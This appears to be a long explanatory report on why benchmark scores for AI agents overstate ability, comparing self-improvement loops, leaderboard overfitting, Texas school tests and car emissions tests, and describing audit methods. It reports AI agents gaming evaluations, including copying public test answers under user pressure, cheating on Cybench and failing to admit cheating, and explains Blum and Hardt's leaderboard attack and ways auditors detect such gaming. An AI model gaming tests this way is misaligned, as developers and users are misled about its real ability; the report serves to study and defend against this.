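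Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far scores overstate accuracy when small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In every generation, the model writes four new versions, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop used 16 questions to choose instructions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused questions. When it used 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

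The effect is easiest to see where little real improvement is left. Hu and Tang started some loops with an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, the measured gains in these loops averaged 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another. In the planned runs, true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. This can happen without any model cheating. After the first rewrite of a crude instruction, most later rewrites made the model worse, but some scored higher by chance on 16 questions.

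Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve the final results. A separate audit on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection did help. It scored only the first and latest instructions, which took a tenth of the search budget and removed the exaggeration on average. A single audit was still off by about 6 points, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. Hu and Tang tested small models editing short instructions, not coding agents.

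A score can drop on a new test because the test is harder, even if the original score wasn't lucky. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two ways of searching for reward functions, the formulas that tell a learning agent what to pursue. CMA-ES concentrates on variations of what has already worked, while random search tries candidates at random. On fresh random seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower than before, where the best score in the search had been 0.71. The winner's curse predicts that drop, but it doesn't predict that all three random-search finalists would score higher, as they did. The new seeds may therefore have differed in difficulty. Evaluators can check for this by also rescoring a solution that the search did not select, such as the starting version.

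### Learning a fixed test from its scores

If the scoring involves no chance, resubmitting the same solution returns the same score. A search can still overfit, because each score gives the agent a little information about the hidden answers, which it can use to choose its next submission. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt describe an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits 200 lists of random answers, which each get about half the questions right, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The contestant discards the lists that scored below 50 percent and takes the majority answer to each question from the remaining hundred or so. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance, and these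 advantages add up, so the combined answers should score about 55 percent. Picking the best of the 200 lists would give about 52 percent. Both methods would score about 50 percent on new questions.

The advantage from voting grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, and voting over 1,000 random lists would bring the score to about 61 percent. Merging the features of an agent's highest-scoring attempts may have a similar, unintended effect.

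Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder mechanism, limits what the leaderboard reveals:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, for example 1 point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser scores it on the hidden answers and compares the result with the contestant's best published score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
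4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best score again.

If a contestant's published best is 71, a new score of 71.6 still appears as 71, and a score of 72.3 appears as 72. The attack requires knowing which random lists are slightly better than others, and the Ladder hides nearly all of those differences. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can rise at most about a hundred times, regardless of the number of submissions, so the replies reveal little about the answers.

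For *k* submissions and *n* test questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the Ladder's published best score grows no faster than (log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error that grows like (*k* / *n*)<sup>1/2</sup>. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that error by ten but raises the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter. Some overfitting is unavoidable, because Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about (log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/2</sup>. This minimum grows with *k* about as slowly as the gain from luck in the table above.

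*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout that works on a similar principle. The analyst can see the training data, but a program guards the held-out data. If a result is about the same on both, the program only confirms it. If the results differ, the program returns the held-out value with random noise added, and it does this only a limited number of times. In a test with purely random data, where no method can be right more than 50 percent of the time, an analyst who reused an ordinary held-out set to select variables got a reported accuracy of over 63 percent. The reusable holdout prevented this, though the accuracy it reported was off by up to 4 points.

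People overfit leaderboards less than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition and found that the public scores differed from the final ones by no more than chance would explain. As a possible reason, they suggest that contestants who only check whether a new method is clearly better than their last one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. An agent that keeps every gain, however small, lacks this protection against overfitting.

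A fleet of agents makes the problem harder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one contestant holds several accounts, the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Arcadia's agents read each other's results, so six of them with separate Ladders would be like one contestant with six accounts. Treating the fleet as a single contestant would avoid the need for extra test data.

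Organisers can also allow fewer submissions, which may change how agents work as well as how much they learn about the test. In *AutoMark* (2026), agents try to invent better watermarks, hidden signals that identify text written by AI. In one run, GPT-6 Astra used 10 of its 11 submissions in about four hours on one scheme and eight variants of it. The agents that took over had one submission left, and they built and tested 15 new schemes on their own machines before choosing what to submit.

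### Pressure from users

The agents described so far had to infer the hidden answers from scores. In everyday work, the answers are often in a file the agent can open, and the user looks only at the score. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, built AgentPressureBench to study this situation. Its 34 tasks come from Kaggle competitions and involve tables, text or images. Each task has a public test whose answers are in the agent's workspace and a private test the agent cannot see. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one.

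The researchers ran 13 agents three times on each task, for a total of 1,326 runs. In 403 of them, or 30 percent, the agent used the public answers as a shortcut at least once. Such runs occurred on every task, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only agent that never took the shortcut. An AI judge identified the cases by reading the agents' code. People checked a sample of 214 rounds and found that the judge had missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged 2, so the true number is probably higher.

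Agents that did better on the private tests also exploited the public tests more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 over the first five rounds. Better agents may be quicker to find the answer file and realize they can use it, just as newer models found more of the planted clues in *CheatBench*.

How an agent exploits the answers affects how suspicious its score looks. OpenAI's GPT models exploited them in 61 percent of runs, and in 94 percent of the exploitative rounds they copied the answers directly. Many of those runs reached a perfect score and stopped, which is hard to overlook. Anthropic's Claude models exploited the answers in 27 percent of runs, usually by training their program on them, and their runs were more likely to continue to the last round. Training on the public answers can raise a score in moderate steps, which would be harder for an outsider to tell from honest progress.

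The gap between public and private scores shows how much copying inflated the public score. On a task of locating Japanese characters in old documents, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the answers and scored 1.00 in public and 0.00 in private. On a Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the answers and scored 1.00 in public, but it scored 0.97 in private. When the instructions forbade copying, it scored 0.97 on both, so copying had added only 0.03 to its public score.

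In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the tone of the user's messages. Each row of the table covers twelve runs, by four agents on three tasks.

| User's tone | Exploited by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Private performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25% | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 58% | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| Demanding | 75% | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 42% | 12.2 | 0.31 |

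The first exploit came more than 15 rounds earlier with demanding messages than with friendly ones. Abusive messages partly reversed the trend, but twelve runs per row are too few to say why. Private performance was by far the best with the friendly user, though it is based on rank rather than raw score.

The standard instructions did not forbid using the public answers, and an agent might reasonably treat any file in its workspace as material to work with. Exploitation fell from 100 to 75 percent of runs when the researchers described the answers as part of a held-out test, and to 8 percent, or one run in twelve, when they explicitly banned using them for training, tuning or prediction. The ban worked much better than Arcadia's interventions, perhaps because it named a specific action and was part of the instructions from the start, while Arcadia's agents received a new request that conflicted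 with their original goal.

### Higher scores from worse systems

A search for higher scores can make a system worse even when the scores contain no luck, the test is not overfitted and no agent looks at the answers. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for systems that repeatedly update themselves and accept an update only if it raises a time-limited score. Its Proposition 2 constructs a series of updates that each raise that score while lowering the true score, which is the number of tasks the system would solve with unlimited time.

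Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks. The first version of a system solves all of them but slightly exceeds the time limit on each, so its timed score is zero. Each update makes the system fast enough to finish one more task in time, but unable to solve another.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time (timed score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
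| 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

After ten updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 10 in equal steps, and the true score has fallen from 20 to 10. The test measures the timed score perfectly at every step, but it doesn't detect the lost task because a slow solution already counted as a failure.

Testing the final version with a longer time limit would expose the loss, but rescoring it or giving it new tasks of the same kind under the same limit would not. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the short limit for routine updates and occasionally evaluating the system with a longer one. In the example, the system would score 15 on a longer test after five updates, compared with 20 at the start. Developers need the first version's score under the longer limit to make this comparison, so they have to run that test early or keep a copy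 of that version.

The proposition shows only that such a decline is possible. Real updates would rarely trade performance on one task for performance on another so neatly. For a user who needs quick answers, the timed score may also be the more relevant one. Moser and colleagues also don't know how quickly a system could decline if it adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a less clear-cut case of the same problem, in which coding agents worked for 123 rounds to improve a simulated kitchen robot. The robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. Every change to its skills had to pass physical tests in simulation before it was accepted. Accepted changes kept accumulating, but the robot never completed the task.

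Some of the tests measured the wrong thing. One treated any point within a sphere around the robot's arm as reachable, so the agent learned to park the robot exactly at the edge of the sphere, where the arm could not grasp the object. Chance also affected the results. When the system repeated comparisons in which the old and new versions had differed, nearly half of the differences disappeared. A count of accepted improvements would have shown steady progress, but Wang could see that there was none because the robot also attempted the whole task in every round.

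## What do school tests and car emissions tests show?

The kitchen robot's lack of progress was obvious because Wang measured its performance in two ways every round. AI benchmarks rarely have a second measurement going back more than a few months, but school tests in Texas and emissions tests for European cars had one covering years. In both cases the official results improved greatly, but most of the improvement did not appear in the second measurement.

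### Two tests of Texas pupils

From 1994, Texas tested reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10 with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own classes. The state published the questions afterwards, and the next year's looked much the same, so schools could practise for them.

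The second measurement was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils across the United States. Nobody is rewarded or punished for a NAEP result. Trained administrators instead of class teachers run the test, and each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, so the test is hard to prepare for.

This makes NAEP useful as an audit of the state test. If pupils have become better readers, their scores should rise on both tests, but if they have only practised TAAS-style questions, their scores should rise much more on TAAS. Pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count, but that should lower their NAEP scores by about the same amount each time and so have little effect on the gains.

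Klein, Hamilton and colleagues made this comparison at the research organisation RAND in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). They expressed the gains in standard deviations so that they could compare tests with different scales. A gain of half a standard deviation would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 69th percentile of the original group.

Between 1994 and 1998, the NAEP reading scores of Texas fourth-graders rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Their TAAS scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. Roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, or more than half of the TAAS gain, therefore did not appear on NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas did well on NAEP, with gains of 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, but the TAAS gains between 1994 and 1998 were much larger.

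The two tests also gave different results on whether black pupils were catching up. On NAEP, the average white fourth-grader in 1998 was one standard deviation ahead of the average black fourth-grader in reading, slightly more than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk considerably. A ceiling effect may partly explain the discrepancy, since some pupils answered nearly every TAAS question correctly and had little room to improve. But a ceiling would also have held down TAAS gains, so without it the difference between the gains on the two tests would have been even larger.

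### The replies to RAND

The paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was running. Texas officials called the paper "shoddy research", according to Education World's *RAND Report Questions Texas Test Gains*.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* made a more substantial objection. TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP did not, so scores would naturally rise more on TAAS. This is a good point, because some of the missing gain may be real learning that NAEP doesn't test. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail, but they had anticipated the objection by asking how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. A difference in curriculum also doesn't easily explain why the gap between black and white pupils shrank on one test and grew on the other.

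Another objection came from inside RAND. A few months earlier, David Grissmer had published a much longer study that adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and used all seven state NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996. He found that Texas's gains were among the highest of any state, and he stood by this after the second paper appeared, according to FreedomWorks' *The Real Improvement in Texas Schools*, an opinion piece on a campaign group's website. But that dispute is about how Texas compares with other states. Texas's NAEP gain could be larger than most other states' and still be much smaller than its TAAS gain.

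The critics had a stronger case against a smaller part of the paper. Klein and colleagues had given three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The schools' average scores on these tests correlated strongly with each other (0.71 to 0.88) but hardly at all with their TAAS averages. Poorer schools also did worse on the other tests, as one would expect, but not on TAAS. Education Next replied that across all Texas schools, poverty and TAAS scores were related in the usual way. The 20 schools weren't chosen to be representative, so their results can't outweigh the statewide pattern, and Klein and colleagues had themselves warned against generalising from them.

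### Pupils who did not count

A school can also raise its average by leaving out weak pupils, much as a developer could raise a benchmark score by skipping tasks that its model fails. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) studied this in six large Florida counties. In 1996–97 Florida introduced a test that it used to identify weak schools, and the state did not count the scores of pupils with most kinds of disability.

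The share of pupils in these exempt categories rose from 7.3 percent in 1991–92 to 8.8 percent in the year before the test began and 10.8 percent in 1998–99, an average of half a point a year. Much of the rise came before the test began. Some schools may have been preparing for it, but the classification of disabilities may also have been changing for other reasons.

Figlio and Getzler followed individual pupils and estimated that the test raised the share of pupils exempt from it by 5.6 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with a total rise of 3.5 points over the period. Adding a time trend cut the estimate to 1 point for better-off pupils but left it at about 5 points for pupils from low-income families.

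The grade-by-grade figures are more convincing. Fourth grade was the first in which a pupil's score could hurt the school. After the test began, the share of low-income pupils whom schools moved into an exempt category between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3 to 3.8 percent. The share did not change significantly for better-off pupils, or between the other elementary grades.

Texas schools did much the same. Figlio and Getzler report that Cullen and Reback (2002) used sharp cut-offs in the state's school rewards to show that schools changed who took the test in response. *Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) found that elementary schools disproportionately kept low-achieving pupils out of the state test, TAAS, through special education, language exemptions and missing scores. The resulting gains did not appear on the Stanford 9, another low-stakes test.

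Pupils' later education and earnings provide another check on score gains. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that pupils at Texas schools in danger of a failing grade were later more likely to graduate from a four-year college and earned more at 25. Better schools trying to win a high rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting low scorers, who were later less likely to finish college and earned less. The same testing programme therefore produced real learning in some schools and gaming in others.

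### Correcting the audit

NAEP had a similar problem, although schools had nothing to gain from a high NAEP score. After a change in federal law, schools had to specify what help each disabled pupil needed in tests, such as extra time. NAEP's main sample did not allow such help, so many of these pupils could not be tested. Of the 38 states that took part in the eighth-grade mathematics test in both 1996 and 2000, 27 excluded a larger share of pupils in 2000, according to Education Week (2000).

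In an appendix to the National Center for Education Statistics' *NAEP Validity Studies* (2003), Don McLaughlin estimated what the gains would have been if everyone had taken the test. School staff fill in a questionnaire for every sampled pupil with a disability or limited English, even if the pupil is excluded. McLaughlin used the pupils who took the test to work out how questionnaire answers relate to scores. For example, pupils working a year below grade level in reading tended to score lower in mathematics. He then predicted scores for the excluded pupils and included them in the state averages.

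| Mathematics, 1996 to 2000 | Grade 4 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|
| States compared | 37 | 35 |
| Pupils excluded in 1996 | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| Pupils excluded in 2000 | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Average gain as reported (points) | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Average gain with excluded pupils (points) | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The share of pupils excluded from testing rose by less than two percentage points, but this accounted for 28 percent of the reported gain in grade 4 and 43 percent in grade 8. In Texas, the excluded share of fourth-graders rose by 5.1 points, and the state's gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for exclusions. California tested a larger share of its pupils than before, and its gain became significant only after the correction.

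NAEP's *Investigating the Potential Effects of Exclusion Rates on Assessment Results* found that states where exclusion rates rose between 2003 and 2005 tended to show larger gains in reading and mathematics, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.63. Comparing states in 2005 alone would not have revealed this pattern, because states with higher exclusion rates that year did not have higher scores. According to the same page, exclusions do not explain all of the gains.

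The correction depends on a guess about how pupils who never took the test would have scored. Hedges and Bandeira de Mello (2013), in *A Validity Study of the NAEP Full Population Estimates*, checked this guess using results from 2011, when NAEP offered excluded pupils a calculator or an easier set of questions. Of 5,049 excluded pupils, 1,197 took part. The predicted scores were probably 0 to 10 points too high, which suggests that the correction is too small. But the error from ignoring excluded pupils, which amounts to assuming they would have scored the average, was about ten times as large. The pupils who took part were among the more able of those excluded, so the correction may work less well for the rest. The National Center for Education Statistics publishes corrected figures for research but does not treat them as official scores.

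### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

For cars, the official result is the carbon dioxide a new model emits per kilometre, which is proportional to the fuel it burns. Until 2017, manufacturers measured it under the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that a car follows on rollers in a laboratory. In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on these figures, with penalties. The official average then fell by about 3 percent a year, compared with 1 percent before.

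The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared the official figures with real driving since 2012. Its longest detailed series comes from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their mileage and the fuel they buy. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, matched about 187,000 cars from the site with their official figures and applied the average gap to the whole EU fleet. In the table, the gap is the difference between real-world and official emissions as a percentage of the official figure.

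| Year | Official (g/km) | Real-world estimate (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
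| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The official figure fell by 51 grams and the real-world estimate by only 19, so about 63 percent of the official improvement did not happen on the road. The gap grew for about fifteen years, never by much more than 4 points in one year. Real progress also sped up once manufacturers faced binding limits. The real-world estimate fell by 2 grams between 2001 and 2007 and by 16 grams in the next eight years.

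Drivers who log their fuel on a website may not be typical, but their results agree with the German Mobility Panel, a survey designed to represent the population. The gap also grew in all 15 of the sources that Tietge and colleagues collected, which cover about 1.3 million cars in eight countries and include company-car fuel cards and magazine road tests. The combined data show a gap of 8 percent in 2001 and 39 percent in 2017, when it cost the average buyer about 400 euros a year in unexpected fuel.

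### Where the gap came from

The comparison with real driving shows the size of the gap but not its cause, so researchers examined the test procedure. Before a laboratory test, engineers set the rollers to imitate air resistance and friction, using values that the manufacturer supplies. Independent testers measured higher resistance for the same cars. Kühlwein (2016) estimated that the manufacturers' values accounted for more than a third of the gap. According to Tietge and colleagues, Stewart and colleagues (2015) attributed more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory test. These shares may overlap, so they can't be added together.

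Technology explains a smaller part of the gap between fuel use in the test and on the road, and it can do so without anyone breaking a rule. Air conditioning uses fuel on the road but is off during the test, and systems that stop the engine when the car is stationary save more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving.

The gap for an individual model often rose sharply when the manufacturer introduced a new version. Manufacturers redesign different models in different years, so the average gap for all new cars presumably rose smoothly and hid these jumps.

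The gap kept widening for several years after the ICCT published its first analysis in 2012, which covered cars built up to 2010 and found a gap of 21 percent. Tietge and colleagues offer several reasons why it levelled off after 2015. Manufacturers had already met that year's target, they may have run out of flexibilities to exploit, and the diesel emissions scandal had brought more scrutiny and reduced sales of diesel cars, which have larger gaps.

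A new laboratory test began to replace the old one in September 2017. The ICCT expected the new test to halve the gap but warned that it contained new loopholes, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* reports that the EU also decided to require manufacturers to disclose readings from fuel meters inside new cars from 2021.

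### Is real driving a fair comparison?

A defender of the official figures can reply that a laboratory test holds conditions constant so that buyers and regulators can compare cars, and isn't meant to reproduce everyone's driving. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* confirms that fuel use on the road depends heavily on driving style, traffic and how the car is equipped.

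When testers at the Spanish website km77.com lowered their top speed from 170 to 120 kilometres an hour, the gap they measured for 2017 models was 24 percent instead of 48. The gap depends on how the cars are driven, so no single figure for it is correct, and some gap would exist even if manufacturers did not exploit the tests.

Driving conditions can explain the growth of the gap only if they changed over time. The motoring association Touring Club Schweiz says its driver and driving style have stayed the same since 1996. It tests only about 20 cars a year, so its results are noisy, but the gap it measured still grew by about 35 points in two decades.

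This reasoning also applies to the Texas tests. A second measurement can cover somewhat different things from the official one and still be a useful check on the trend, as long as that difference stays constant. NAEP's exclusions are a case where it did not. If km77.com had joined its old and new results into one series, readers would have seen the gap halve even though the cars were the same.

The second measurement must also start early enough to show whether the gap between the two results has grown. NAEP tested Texas fourth-graders in mathematics in 1992, before TAAS was fully in use, and drivers' fuel-use records go back to cars built in 2001.

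## How can an audit or a rerun expose a normal-looking score?

NAEP and the drivers' fuel records already existed when people began to doubt the official results. An AI developer usually has to create the second measurement. A full audit has six steps:

1. Choose runs at random, including ones with unremarkable scores.
2. Read their trajectories.
3. Check that the harness graded and recorded them correctly.
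4. Rerun the benchmark with the known shortcuts closed.
5. Test the system on fresh tasks.
6. Rerun an old model as a fixed reference.

The first three steps use records the developer already has, so they require few extra resources. Reading trajectories shows which shortcuts an agent used, but not how many points they added. A sealed rerun measures those points, but only for shortcuts that someone has already found and closed.

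### Choosing the runs

An auditor who reads only suspicious runs may find gaming but can't tell how common it is. Shao and colleagues applied their audit method, HackDetect, to 2,385 trajectories and found problems in 21.7 percent of those from SWE-bench Verified. They had picked trajectories that looked suspicious, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

If an auditor reads 60 randomly chosen passes and finds no gaming, the integrity gap is probably below 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 passes, again with no gaming found. The auditor can also compare equal-sized samples from early and late points on the score curve to see whether the gap has grown.

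An audit should sample failed attempts as well as passes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failed. The benchmarks test agents that operate websites and desktop software. The verdict was wrong in 15.3 percent of cases, usually because the checker had rejected a correct solution. Some tasks were impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. If a benchmark's maintainers repair such faults between two model releases, the later score rises without any gaming or progress, and an auditor who reads only passes would not find out why.

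### Reading the trajectories

A trajectory can run to hundreds of steps, so AI models do most of the reading. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI ran the 3,810 passes in their study through a four-stage pipeline.

1. **Pre-scan.** An ordinary program searches the trajectory for warning signs, such as commands that read the project's history, contact with outside websites, or use of the grader's files. If the agent looked at the history, the program compares what it saw with what it submitted. Every pass goes to the next stage, even if the scan finds nothing.
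2. **First judge.** An AI model reads the trajectory, the warning signs, the verifier's output and the submission. It labels the pass as legitimate, unearned, or a violation, which requires evidence of a deliberate trick.
3. **Opposing judge.** A second judge challenges that label. If the first judge accepted the pass, the second looks for a violation without knowing the first verdict. If the first judge rejected it, the second sees the reasons and tests whether the evidence supports them.
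4. **Arbitration.** If the judges disagree, a different AI model decides. Disagreements changed the result in 7.9 percent of cases.

A pass counts as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had learned the first six characters of the correct answer. It then made up a constant that happened to produce an answer beginning with those characters, and the judges labelled this a violation. In another benchmark, an agent wrote working tests but put them in a new file, although the marking rules required an existing one. That pass was unearned, but there was no sign of a trick.

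To check the pipeline, two team members independently labelled 39 trajectories. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases (87.2 percent) and on the three-way label in 31 (79.5 percent). The pipeline's label matched theirs in all 31.

This is encouraging but rather weak evidence. The 31 cases on which two people agreed are presumably the clearer ones, and a perfect result on them is still compatible with an error rate of about 9 percent. The 87.2 percent agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect. This implies they would have agreed on about 83 percent of cases by chance, because nearly all their labels fell into one category. The same person was stricter in every disagreement, so they probably had different standards.

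HackDetect has a different weakness, which is that its alarms may be less reliable where cheating is rare. On 53 labelled trajectories from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, it found 29 of the 38 cases in which the agent had copied from a source paper. Of its 31 alarms, 29 were correct (94 percent precision). But copying was very common in this sample, and HackDetect also flagged 2 of the 12 honest solutions. At the same error rates, about four in five alarms would be false on a benchmark where only 5 percent of passes were unearned. Twelve solutions are too few to establish the false alarm rate, and HackDetect made no mistakes on 21 trajectories from another benchmark. Still, auditors should test a judge on many honest runs before using it where they expect little cheating.

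*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with an earlier audit of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours to train a small language model. PostTrainBench's own auditors had ruled on 90 runs and found that in 11 of them the agent had trained on test questions or used a forbidden model. Without seeing the rulings or the scores, the new method flagged 10 of the 11. It missed one run, in which the script that prepared the training data was never recorded.

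The method also flagged about a dozen runs that the auditors had not found guilty. Some may be false alarms, but the method's rules are also broader than the auditors'. For example, they count it as gaming to rerun the same recipe with different random seeds and keep the best score. To limit invented accusations, the AI judge must quote the record, and a program discards any quotation that does not appear there. The judge also answers each of the later questions three times, and the majority answer is used. A typical run needs 652 calls to the judge, so the method suits occasional audits better than constant monitoring.

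An agent's own account of its work is unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Agents can also be mistaken about their own results. Shi and colleagues found that in a contest to train a model faster, only 16 percent of the experiments that agents called improvements beat the best result so far. Auditors therefore have to rely on the commands an agent ran and the output it received.

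### Three audits of one benchmark

How much cheating an audit finds depends heavily on how the auditors look for it. At the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks for *Every Model Cheats*. They found cheating in 78 of 210 passes, or 37.1 percent, and contrasted this with the 0.3 and 3.4 percent reported by two earlier audits.

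The 0.3 percent comes from Hamin and Edelman at CAISI. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, reports the 3.4 percent, or 16 cases among 464 passes. Hamin and Edelman divided by all attempts, including failures, while the other two audits divided by passes. The table gives both shares for the Dreadnode study, which tested each model under three sets of instructions.

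| Audit | Share of passes | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | – | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | 3.4% | – |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule against cheating | 37.1% | 15.4% |
| Same, with an instruction not to cheat | 14.7% | 6.2% |
| Same, with a list of banned actions and a threat of failure | 5.9% | 2.2% |

The choice of denominator accounts for a factor of about two and a half, and the instructions account for another factor of six or seven. With the strictest instructions, the Dreadnode rate is not far from the 3.4 percent that Stein and colleagues found.

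The models also differed. CAISI searched old logs and caught only o3 and GPT-5 solving Cybench tasks with answers from the web. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models, gave them web search tools, and defined cheating more broadly. They counted a pass as cheating if the agent searched for the name of the competition a task came from, even if the search found nothing useful. Stein and colleagues looked for passes that an agent got by finding a published solution or overwriting the tests.

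The Dreadnode team probably also searched more thoroughly than CAISI. When they checked several hundred trajectories by hand, they found that their AI judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searches for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disputes. CAISI had no second check on the passes its tool did not flag, and it describes its 0.3 percent figure as a lower bound.

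None of these rates measures inflation. Kouremetis and colleagues say cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. But when they told it not to cheat, it passed 11 tasks, 9 of them cleanly. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, 11 of them with cheating, to 20 passes, all clean. Across all models, the pass rate was 41.5 percent without a rule against cheating and 42.2 percent with the ordinary instruction.

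The strictest instructions reduced the pass rate to 36.6 percent, of which 34.4 points were clean. If that is roughly what the models could do without cheating, inflation was about 7 points, about half of the 15 that Kouremetis and colleagues attribute to cheating. This estimate is rough because instructions may affect how hard a model tries, and the models still had web access.

Auditors who agree on which attempts involved cheating still have to decide how to score them. METR (2026) normally counts them as failures. When it excluded them for GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of how long a task the model can complete rose from 11.3 hours to 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), according to R&D World. The interval is wide because excluding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks.

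### Checking the harness

Reading trajectories is of limited use if the harness graded or recorded them wrongly. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) rechecked two public leaderboards from their published files, without running any agents. On one of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a general-purpose agent was 13 points behind an agent built specifically for the test, a simulation of airline customer service.

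The harness graded an attempt only if the conversation ended in a certain way, and HAL recorded ungraded attempts as failures. 98 percent of the specialised agent's attempts ended that way, but only 51 percent of the general agent's did. When Liu graded every attempt by the same rule, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 percent and the gap between the two agents closed.

A fault of this kind could also produce a slow rise. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks and the share of attempts that reach the grader rises by half a percentage point each week. Its score then rises by 0.25 percentage points a week, as much as gaming adds in the forty-week example. A sealed rerun would not reveal the fault, because the same harness grades both runs.

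Liu found three other kinds of error:

- HAL listed some runs at exactly twice their true cost, such as $149.98 instead of $74.99.
- In 68 percent of 2,334 airline records, HAL had included the grader's actions among the agent's. In 58 records the agent had not used any tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution. An auditor reading these records could easily misjudge the agent.
- On the second leaderboard, for τ²-bench, Liu regraded old attempts with newer software. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the software misidentified the type of file. It still printed a score for each.

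The original leaderboard figures all looked plausible. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that reached the grader, recording who performed each action, and naming the grader's version beside each score. When maintainers regrade old attempts, they should also list every result that changed. These checks can show that a harness did not apply its own rules, but not that the rules leave a shortcut open. Two leaderboards are too few to tell how common such errors are.

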